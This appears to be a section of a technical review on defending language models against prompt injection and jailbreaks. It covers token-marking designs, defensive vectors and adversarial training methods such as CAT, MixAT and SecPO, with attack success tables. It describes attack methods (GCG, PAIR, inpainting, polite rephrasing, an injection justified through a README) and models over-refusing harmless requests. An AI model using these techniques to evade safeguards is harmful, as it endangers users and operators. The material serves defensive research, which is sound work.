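They trained all the models on examples of injections, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by preference training, which also teaches a model which of two answers is worse. Handwritten injections then succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time with any of the three methods. GCG did far better:

| Model and training | Delimiters (%) | ISE (%) | AIR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
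| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preferences | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, preferences | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preferences | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

ISE looked almost perfect against handwritten injections but then failed nearly half the time on the smallest model, so ASIDE's results against fixed injections are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. Repeating the mark in every layer clearly helped, but GCG ran for only 50 steps against the fine-tuned models and 200 against the others, and a longer search might have found more successful attacks.

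A newer method also builds the origin of each token into the model, partly by adjusting attention. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the method cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 50.71 to 1.44 per cent, and a second gradient attack's from 47.81 to 0.87 per cent. Each attack had 2,000 steps but had to find one string that worked across many prompts, which is harder than optimising a string for a single prompt.

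### Optimised vectors on the defender's side

The vectors that a universal attack appends to harmful requests have a counterpart in defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, put five optimised vectors $t$ in front of the whole input $x$ and leave the model's weights alone. They choose the vectors to minimise the average of

$$L(t) = -\log p(y \mid t, x),$$

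where $y$ is the answer that the undefended model gives to the original prompt. Half of the training prompts contain an injection, so the vectors have to make the model ignore it. On a model with 4,096 numbers per embedding, the search adjusts only 20,480 numbers. An operator who doesn't need the protection can omit the five vectors and get the original model back.

The defensive vectors lie far from the embeddings of ordinary tokens. In Llama 3.1, the absolute values in an ordinary token embedding add up to 34 on average, while those in a defensive vector add up to 4,332. Placing the five vectors at the start hardly changed Llama 3.1's AlpacaEval score, but placing five at the end lowered it from 29.1 to 5.1 per cent.

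Chen and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 31,000 handwritten injections. The average success rate fell from 27.0 to 0.24 per cent, about as low as after fine-tuning the models against injections, and the average AlpacaEval score changed by at most 0.1 points. They also had GPT-4o search for a readable prompt to use as the defence instead. With that prompt, injections still succeeded 20.6 per cent of the time, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 29.8 to 21.4 per cent. The two searches worked differently, so the comparison isn't exact, but defenders seem to gain as much as attackers do from using vectors that match no token in the vocabulary.

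Unlike the tests of RESTA and ASIDE, this study includes an adaptive attack. GCG had access to the defensive vectors and computed its gradients with them in place. It succeeded 48.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 95.2 per cent without the defence. The rate ranged from 24.6 per cent on Llama 3.1 to 73.6 per cent on Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning all the weights for the same purpose lowered GCG's success rate to 28.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues intend the vectors only for injections, where the user is honest but the data contains an attacker's instructions, and make no claim about jailbreaks.

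### Removing the strongest shared direction

Subtracting an average vector weakens some attacks on sentence embeddings. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, apply a similar correction inside text classifiers, but compute it afresh for each text. Their method, PuRe, collects the hidden states from the last layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. It then finds the unit vector $v_1$ along which these rows are largest overall, known as the top principal component, and removes that part from every row:

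$$X' = X - (X v_1)\, v_1^{\top} .$$

Very common words tend to line up with this direction. Wang and colleagues expect removing it to spread the vectors more evenly and leave fewer directions in which a small change can flip the classification. PuRe then combines information across the vectors with a simple form of attention and averages them. The classifier needs ordinary fine-tuning with these steps in place, but no examples of attacks.

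The table shows the accuracy of a BERT classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The attacks replace important words with near-synonyms or introduce misspellings.

| Training | No attack (%) | TextFooler (%) | TextBugger (%) | PWWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 6.3 | 30.4 | 13.8 |
| PuRe | 90.9 | 30.4 | 47.2 | 36.0 |

Here the attacks searched against the defended classifier itself, which makes this a fairer test than one with ready-made prompts. But the attacks predate 2021 and were not built for a defence that behaves randomly. PuRe estimates $v_1$ with a fast randomised method, and much of its success depends on that choice. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same, accuracy under TextFooler was 17.2 per cent with the randomised method, 3.9 per cent with the exact one and 2.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, so removing the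 component exactly gave almost no protection.

One likely explanation is that the attacks choose words by comparing the classifier's scores between queries, and random variation in the scores makes those comparisons unreliable. An attacker could repeat each query and average the results. Wang and colleagues didn't test this approach, an attack that computes gradients through the removal, or one that alters vectors directly.

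PuRe was also much less effective on Qwen2.5, a more recent type of model. Removing one component raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent, and removing three raised it to 13.2 per cent. Removing one brought no gain against the other two attacks. All the models in the study have fewer than a billion parameters and choose among fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

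### Is perfect separation impossible?

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside a model of the usual design can guarantee protection from prompt injection. They concentrate on a model's controlling decisions, such as whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory. In a secure model, these decisions may depend on what an outsider's text means but not on how the outsider encodes it. If $s$ is the operator's text, and $u$ and $u'$ are two outside texts with the same meaning, the controlling decisions $C$ must satisfy

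$$C(s, u) = C(s, u') .$$

A GCG suffix breaks this rule, because it adds nothing to the meaning of a request and still turns a refusal into an answer.

The argument has three premises. One is that outside text influences the controlling decisions through attention, as it must if the model is to use that text at all. Another is that the model can tell where a text came from only by its vectors, and that the vectors of trusted and untrusted text overlap. If the total variation distance between the two groups is TV, which is 0 for identical groups and 1 for groups with no overlap, even the best possible guess about a vector's origin is wrong with probability

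$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{TV}),$$

given equal numbers of both kinds. With a distance of 0.6, that is 20 per cent. The remaining premise is that a meaning has endlessly many encodings, while training covers only finitely many.

The overlap is obvious for single token embeddings, since "the" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email. Depending on the tokenizer, between 61.5 and 82.3 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages. But a model can also use context, so Pant and colleagues have to assume that the groups overlap in their hidden states. To support this assumption, they measured a distance between the hidden states of system prompts and users' messages in Llama 3.1. The groups differed at every layer tested, but this kind of distance can't show whether they still overlap.

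The last step of the proof is weaker still. Correct behaviour on finitely many encodings doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, but it doesn't follow that the model fails on one of them, as the proof concludes. A model that refuses everything and never uses a tool would be useless, but it would satisfy the rule because it makes the same decisions for every encoding. The argument does establish that training and testing on examples can't prove a model secure, which is useful to know but a much weaker result than showing that security is impossible.

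Pant and colleagues treat ASIDE as an early example of a design to which their result doesn't apply, but by their own conditions it seems to be only a partial exception. They require a mark that outsiders can't write, that survives through every layer and that attention can't modify. Typed text can't produce ASIDE's rotation, and just after the lookup the rotated and unrotated vectors are perfectly separable, so the result's premise about overlap fails there. But ASIDE applies the rotation only once, and nothing in its design protects the mark from later layers. AIR comes closer to meeting these conditions because it renews the mark in every layer.

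The other two premises hold for ASIDE as for any ordinary model. Attention still carries the outsider's text into the decisions, and the model has learned how to treat marked text from a limited set of examples. A model can also recognise text as data and still follow the instructions in it, as ASIDE's 28.1 per cent on StruQ shows. The rotation leaves two encodings of the same message as different as before, because it turns both in the same way.

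Pant and colleagues also list designs that their argument clearly doesn't cover, including separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention that structurally blocks untrusted text from controlling decisions, and separate software that decides which tools the model may use. For example, if an email assistant's software requires the user to approve every payment, an injected instruction alone can't trigger one, however the model interprets it.

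## Training a model against perturbed token embeddings

By 2020, researchers were training language models on altered word embeddings, mainly to make them more accurate. SMART and FreeLB, two methods for fine-tuning encoders such as BERT, searched for small changes to the embeddings that disrupted the model's answer, then trained the model to give the same answer anyway. The changes acted as a regulariser, keeping the model from fitting its training examples too closely. In 2024, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, by Xhonneux and colleagues, applied the idea to chatbot safety, testing whether a model that learns to refuse harmful requests while its embeddings are under attack will also resist attacks written as text.

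### An attacker inside the training loop

Adversarial training sets two searches against each other:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner search holds the model's weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the loss, moving each token embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The outer search then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The two alternate throughout training, so each perturbation is computed against the latest weights.

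In image recognition, the inner attack usually aims for any wrong answer. Xhonneux and colleagues give it a specific target instead, a harmful reply $\hat{y}$ to the request $x$, and let it take ten signed gradient steps towards that reply. They set the radius as a fraction of the average length of a token embedding: 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2, 0.075 for Zephyr (a chatbot based on Mistral), and 0.1 for the smaller Gemma and Phi-3. (A table of settings in the appendix has 0.3 for some Gemma and Phi-3 models.)

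Their first method, CAT, minimises the average of three terms:

$$-\tfrac12 \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12 \log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The "toward" term rewards the model for giving a safe reply $y$ under attack, and this reply is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The "away" term penalises the model for making the harmful reply likely. The "utility" term uses unperturbed ordinary conversations, each with a prompt $x_u$ and a good answer $y_u$. Training uses seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

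The away term needs a limit because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the model could keep lowering its loss by making the harmful reply ever less likely. In early experiments this term came to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore gives almost no weight to further decreases once the term drops below a cut-off, usually −5, and limits the toward term in a similar way.

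The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with a frozen copy $p_0$ from before the training:

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)} - \log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

(The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, evidently a mistake, since it would train the model to miss the target.) The first logarithm measures how much more likely the model is to give the safe reply than the harmful one under attack, and the second measures the same for the original model without an attack. With $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2. If the original model made the refusal 20 times as likely as the harmful reply, the new model should make it about 150 times as likely, even when the request is perturbed. A higher ratio raises the loss again, so training doesn't push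 the model towards refusing everything.

### What a training run costs

Before CAT, R2D2 was the only adversarial training method that had clearly made chatbots more robust. It trains on GCG suffixes. To update one suffix, R2D2 takes five GCG steps and tests hundreds of token swaps at each step, which requires 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes. An embedding attack needs 10 forward passes and 10 backward passes.

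Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses about 166 million passes through the model, CAPO 553,000 and CAT 234,000. A single update of a 7-billion-parameter model took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAPO or CAT, though the R2D2 update processed four times as many examples.

### How well the protection carried over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG's gibberish suffixes and with the readable prompts of AutoDAN and PAIR. They used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The last column shows how many of 40 harmless requests, such as one for a chocolate cake recipe, the model answered.

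| Model | Training | GCG (%) | AutoDAN (%) | PAIR (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
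| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

CAT and CAPO protect well against GCG, which is impressive because neither method trains on suffixes. The results against PAIR are uneven. CAT made no difference on Phi-3 and little on Mistral, while CAPO stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3. The good result on Zephyr is also less certain. In the MixAT paper's test of the published Zephyr model, which used a slightly different set of 40 requests, PAIR succeeded 42.5 per cent of the time. MixAT itself is described below.

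A control experiment shows that the perturbation produced the gain. Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same kind of preference training on Gemma and Phi-3 without perturbing the embeddings. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case. When they added an embedding attack of one gradient step to the training, the rate on Gemma fell by 62.5 points.

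They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma, so it is weak evidence that robustness to one attack generally predicts robustness to the other.

None of the training protected the models from an embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size. The attack's loss went to zero on every model. The training therefore does little to hinder an attacker who can set the embedding vectors freely, and mainly helps operators whose users can only enter text.

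### Refusing because of the grammar

The R2D2 model scored low on harmless requests because it had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Most requests in HarmBench take this form, beginning with phrases like "Tell me" or "Give instructions". The model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused harmful requests phrased as commands but answered them when they were phrased as polite questions.

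Xhonneux and colleagues noticed this pattern in their own models too, though it was weaker in their measurements. When they rephrased the harmful requests politely, without any other attack, 12.5 per cent succeeded against R2D2, 15 per cent against Mistral with CAT and none against Zephyr with CAT.

Standard tests can miss the problem because researchers usually measure safety with the chat template, the markers that mark text as a conversation, but measure general knowledge without it. A model that refuses many questions in conversation can therefore still get a good knowledge score. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions from the MMLU knowledge test, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

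### Why small movements help against words

A radius of 0.05 to 0.1 excludes nearly every text attack, because swapping one token for another typically moves an embedding by more than its own length, as an earlier section showed. Two effects probably help explain how training within such a small radius led to these results.

The toy model from earlier sections, which refuses when $2x - y$ is above 0, illustrates the first. Token A scores 1.8, and token D, which is 2.60 away from A, scores −2.5, so the model answers it. Suppose training can only add a constant to the score, and the developer trains the model to refuse everything within a distance of 2 from A. The lowest score in that region is $1.8 - 2\sqrt5$, or about −2.7, so the constant has to be at least 2.7. With a constant of 2.7, D scores 0.2, so the model refuses it too, even though D lies outside the radius. But the model now also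 refuses any harmless token that used to score between −2.7 and 0.

The second effect is that an optimised perturbation moves the embedding straight towards the boundary, while a token swap can only move it to another token's embedding. Swapping A for D lowers the score by 4.3 over a distance of 2.60. The optimised perturbation lowers it by the same amount over a distance of 1.92.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more in thousands of dimensions. Suppose token embeddings had length 1 and pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An embedding would typically extend only 1/64, or 0.016, along the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The best of 32,000 tokens would extend about four times as far, or roughly 0.065. Swapping to that token would move the embedding by 1.41, but if the loss changed linearly, the swap would lower it no more than a perturbation of about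 0.065 in that direction, which is within the range of radii used for CAT.

The agreement is partly luck, since real embeddings aren't random and a real loss is highly nonlinear over such distances. But the estimate shows how training on perturbations too small to reach any other token can still prepare a model for the effect of a token swap on its loss. It applies much less to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request and changes its apparent purpose.

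### A proof for a simpler model

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first mathematical account of why training against perturbed embeddings also protects a model against attacks on its input text. It analyses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a hidden rule $y = w \cdot x$, with a new $w$ for each prompt, plus one more $x$ whose $y$ the model has to predict. The model is a single attention layer without the softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W$ that turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$.

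During training, an attacker perturbs the embeddings $Wx_i$ by up to $\varepsilon$. During testing, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, moving the last $M$ of the $x_i$ by up to $\rho$, which plays the part of an adversarial suffix. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this second attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

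The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is $\sigma_{\min}$. A larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound by increasing its denominator, so training on perturbed embeddings limits the damage from perturbed inputs, at least in this model.

The bound also favours a matrix that stretches all directions about equally. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and two singular values of 1, the sum divided by the denominator is 1.9. With singular values of 1.4 and 0.2, which have the same sum of squares, it is 60.

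The proof leaves most of the original puzzle open. Its inputs are continuous, so the attacker at test time can make small movements in any direction, as in training, whereas an attacker who edits text has to jump between a limited set of tokens. The proof also replaces the true training loss with a larger one that is easier to solve, and it assumes a particular starting point for the weights.

A falling upper bound doesn't show that the error falls, and the singular values are those of the trained matrix, which may change with the radius. The effect may also be very small. If the smallest singular value were 1, raising the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 would reduce the first term by less than 0.01 per cent.

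The solution also contains a counterpart to over-refusal. If the embedding matrix stays the same, increasing the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks the trained model's prediction towards zero. With a huge radius, the model would predict roughly zero regardless of the examples, so attackers couldn't mislead it but it would also be useless.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

Fu and Wang turned the point about singular values into a training method, ER-CAT, which adds a penalty to CAT's loss:

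$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2 .$$

The penalty pulls every singular value towards the average $\bar\sigma$. The table shows PAIR's success rate on 100 harmful requests and the share of ordinary requests on which a judge model preferred the chatbot's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

| Model | PAIR, no training (%) | PAIR, CAT (%) | PAIR, ER-CAT (%) | Preferred, no training (%) | Preferred, CAT (%) | Preferred, ER-CAT (%) |
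|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 64.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 21.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better balance between robustness and usefulness. That conclusion is reasonable for Vicuna, which kept most of its quality, and for Llama 2, which became clearly more robust and lost little quality. But ER-CAT didn't improve both measures on any of the six models, and on Llama 3.1 it lowered quality by 16 points while raising robustness against PAIR by about one point.

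It is also doubtful that the penalty caused the differences. The adversarial part of the loss had a weight of 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could explain why Vicuna and Mistral stayed more useful but were less robust. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 made no consistent difference. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancelled much of the change. The experiments therefore do little to confirm the theory.

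In the CAT results in the table, PAIR's success rate on Mistral fell to 12.2 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent in the original study, but the model's answers became so poor that the judge seldom preferred them. The two studies used different versions of Mistral and different tests, so their results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that enough training of this kind can make a model robust to readable attacks, but with a loss of quality that few operators would accept.

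### Perturbing around rewritten requests

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, blame CAT's weakness against readable attacks on where the perturbations start. CAT explores a small ball around each plain harmful request, and a persuasive rewrite of the request lies far outside it. MixAT moves the ball. If $R(x)$ is a set of rewrites of the request $x$, the training attack can reach

$$\{\,E(x') + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}.$$

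Another language model rewrites requests using one of 40 persuasion techniques, at a cost of less than a dollar per training run. Half of the training batches start from these rewrites and half from plain requests. The embedding attack then makes fine adjustments to the embeddings.

The table compares MixAT with the methods it combines, on Zephyr. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded, counting direct requests and four kinds of attack not shown separately. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions designed to look suspicious.

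| Training | PAIR (%) | GCG (%) | Any attack (%) | Suspicious-looking questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Perturbations only (CAT) | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewrites only | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Both, in separate batches | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Perturbed rewrites (MixAT) | 0 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

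Training on perturbations stopped nearly all GCG suffixes but let many of PAIR's prompts through, and training on rewrites did the reverse. Training on both, even in separate batches, removed most of these weaknesses. Perturbing the rewrites helped slightly more, though the difference on Zephyr was only three requests out of 40.

The last column supports the idea that perturbation training makes a model more likely to refuse in general. Zephyr answered 94 per cent of the suspicious-looking questions after training on rewrites alone, but only about half after CAT. Compared with CAT, MixAT left Zephyr answering more of these questions and Llama 3 8B answering fewer, at 40 per cent.

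Dékány and colleagues also tried computing all the training attacks in advance, against the original model. On Llama 3, this raised the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 25 to 52.5 per cent. The model soon learns to resist perturbations that worked at the start of training, so new ones have to be computed as it changes. MixAT also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, where at least one attack succeeded on 7.5 per cent of requests, compared with 82.5 per cent after CAT.

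### Requests that nobody thought to include

A model can withstand an optimised suffix and still answer the same harmful request when it is rephrased in the past tense or translated into another language. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures come from the limited range of training requests rather than from the inner attack. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss near each request in a fixed collection, but a few hundred requests cover very little of what people might write, and stronger perturbations around the same requests don't widen that coverage.

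Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model to get more varied requests, in a method they call DAT. Ordinary chatbots generate text from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part, so it can start from a harmful reply and produce prompts that might have led to it. For each type of harmful behaviour, they generated 1,000 such prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were defending, and ran CAT on those.

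The same technique can be used as a strong attack, called inpainting. The table gives attack success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 requests. "Random changes" is an attack that tries many random alterations of the prompt, and "any attack" also includes direct requests.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Random changes (%) | Inpainting (%) | Any attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
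| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Diffusion prompts with perturbation (DAT) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

CAT and even MixAT look nearly perfect until they are tested against the inpainting attack. Training on diffusion prompts removes much of this weakness, but the embedding perturbations are still necessary, because without them random changes succeeded 88 per cent of the time. As in MixAT, the text and the perturbations have different roles, but the text here is more varied.

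DAT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the kind of prompt used in its hardest test, and MixAT was not. On the other attacks DAT did about as well as CAT, so nearly all of its lead in the last column comes from inpainting. The main comparison doesn't include past-tense or translated requests, although failures on these motivated the work. Varying the training prompts gives better evidence. Inpainting succeeded 54 per cent of the time after training with one diffusion prompt per behaviour, and 22 per cent with 16. Training on 16 prompts that had failed to get harmful answers from the original model helped much less than training on 16 that had worked.

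Hu and colleagues also dropped the perturbation radius for both DAT and their own version of CAT. Only the number of gradient steps limits the attack, though a few small steps still can't move the embeddings far. The success of this version suggests that the exact radius matters less than having a perturbation that adapts to the model.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT averages its loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so many easy refusals can hide one request that still gets through. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the embedding attack as it is and changes the average. A request with loss $L_i$ gets the weight

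$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}} .$$

If two requests have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88 per cent of the weight when $\tau = 1$, but only 55 per cent when $\tau = 10$. WARDEN assumes that the real mix of requests may differ from the training mix by a limited amount. It trains for the worst mix within that limit, which produces these weights. The best version recalculates $\tau$ for every batch.

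On Mistral, adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered the average success rate of four attacks from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent, and adding it to CAT lowered the rate from 10.0 to about 5.7 per cent. WARDEN helped less where the rate was already low, as on Llama 2 with CAPO, where it was already zero. On Zephyr, adding WARDEN to CAPO cut the average from 22.6 to 12.1 per cent, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent.

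The four attacks were direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. They don't include PAIR or anything like inpainting, so WARDEN hasn't been tested on the attacks that CAT handles worst. Reweighting can't add kinds of request missing from the training data, and Zhang and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing against substantially different attacks.

### A failure with prompt injection

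All the successes so far concern jailbreaks, not prompt injections, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models against injections as strong as a real attacker's. Even the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about a minute of computing per example, so the team tried optimising the input embeddings instead. This was faster, but they did not find it effective.

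They turned to a search through text. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections per round, the model under training responds to them, and another language model scores how close each injection came to succeeding. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, training uses the best injection found. For Llama 3.1 8B, this took 18 hours on 16 powerful graphics processors.

SecPO's loss resembles CAPO's and uses the same quantity $h$, but $y$ is a correct answer to the user, $\hat{y}$ is a response that follows the injection, and injected text replaces the perturbation. As in CAPO, the frozen copy receives the input without the attack. The older loss gave the frozen copy the injected text as well, which tied the new model to the behaviour of a model that follows injections. SecPO minimises $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a larger $h$ always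 lowers the loss.

Chen and colleagues tested the resulting models with three attacks not used in training. All three used language models to write injections. The first two had 800 attempts per example and the third had 10, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Genetic search (%) | Tree search (%) | Trained attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections, older loss | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
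| Searched injections, older loss | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Searched injections, SecPO loss | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

The model's average score on ordinary tasks stayed at about 47 per cent throughout. Training a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6 27B, on the same injections worked about as well. Training against adaptive attacks can evidently protect a model from prompt injection, so the problem with the embedding version was probably the perturbations.

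The most important difference from CAT may be the behaviour the training has to produce. CAT teaches a model to give one fixed refusal to recognisably harmful requests, and a general push towards refusing, like the added constant in the toy model, can achieve much of this. With an injection, the model should carry out the user's task and ignore one part of the data, so the right response is different every time. The injected instruction is often harmless. In one training example it is a request for an anagram of "fire", which would be fine if it came from the user. The model therefore has to learn where an instruction came from, which a push towards refusal doesn't teach.

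The tests by Chen and colleagues were also harder because they focused on fluent attacks, against which CAT is weakest. Embedding perturbations protected best against GCG, whose suffixes are finely tuned to one model, and worst against fluent rewrites. Chen and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their main tests, arguing that a simple filter catches unreadable text, and gave fluent attackers hundreds of attempts. Training on fixed injections had already cut the success rate of simple, prewritten injections to 1.8 per cent, so the perturbations had to improve protection against the fluent attacks.

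The injections that still worked on the finished Qwen model were very different from small changes to the embedding vectors. They often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, a user asked the model to repair a programming environment, and according to a README file in the project, the tests would pass only if the model also wrote and ran a program with weak cryptography. The model did both. Slightly altering the embeddings of a bare command to write that program would not add the false reason that made the model comply.

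## Training a model against perturbed hidden layers

Training a model against small perturbations of its token embeddings prepares it well for GCG's suffixes but poorly for rewrites, which replace most of the tokens. Some researchers therefore perturb the hidden states in later layers, hoping that a harmful request produces similar hidden states however it is worded. Others retrain the model, without simulating an attack, so that harmful text no longer produces the same hidden states as before.

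### Why go deeper

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives the main argument for this kind of training, which is that a failure testers would struggle to trigger with a prompt may be easy to trigger by changing a hidden state. The number of possible prompts is enormous, but a model extracts far fewer concepts from them, and its layers represent those concepts in an increasingly compressed and abstract form.

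Suppose the first layer of the toy model computes the refusal score $2x - y$ and passes only this score to the later layers. Token A, at (1.0, 0.2), and a token at (5.0, 8.2) would both score 1.8, although their embeddings are 8.9 apart. No practical radius around A would include the other token, but training the later layers to refuse even when the score drops by 2 protects both.

Real hidden states are much less tidy, and a perturbation can produce states that no prompt could. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training can then cover failures that nobody has found a prompt for. They don't aim to stop an attacker who can alter hidden states. In the earlier test of a model with latent adversarial training, steering usually succeeded.

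Casper and colleagues use perturbations that make the correct output less likely, without targeting any particular output. In a text classifier with 24 layers, perturbing layer 3 gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness than perturbing the embeddings, but only by about 1 per cent on their summary measure. In some settings, training with either kind of perturbation made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that they had planted in it.

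### Aiming at a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the perturbation a target. They split the model into two parts. The first part, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into hidden states, and the second, $g$, turns those hidden states into probabilities for the answer. Each training example has a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$ and a safe answer $y$. The attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful answer likely:

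$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

Training then holds $\delta^*$ fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss for the safe answer, $L(g(f(x)+\delta^*), y)$. As in CAT, training also makes the harmful answer less likely and includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once. For jailbreaks, they chose layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, set a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer, and optimised the four perturbations together. They perturbed only the prompt positions, because the attack and the model's training have different target answers. A later implementation, in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a radius of 6.0 and 16 gradient steps per attack.

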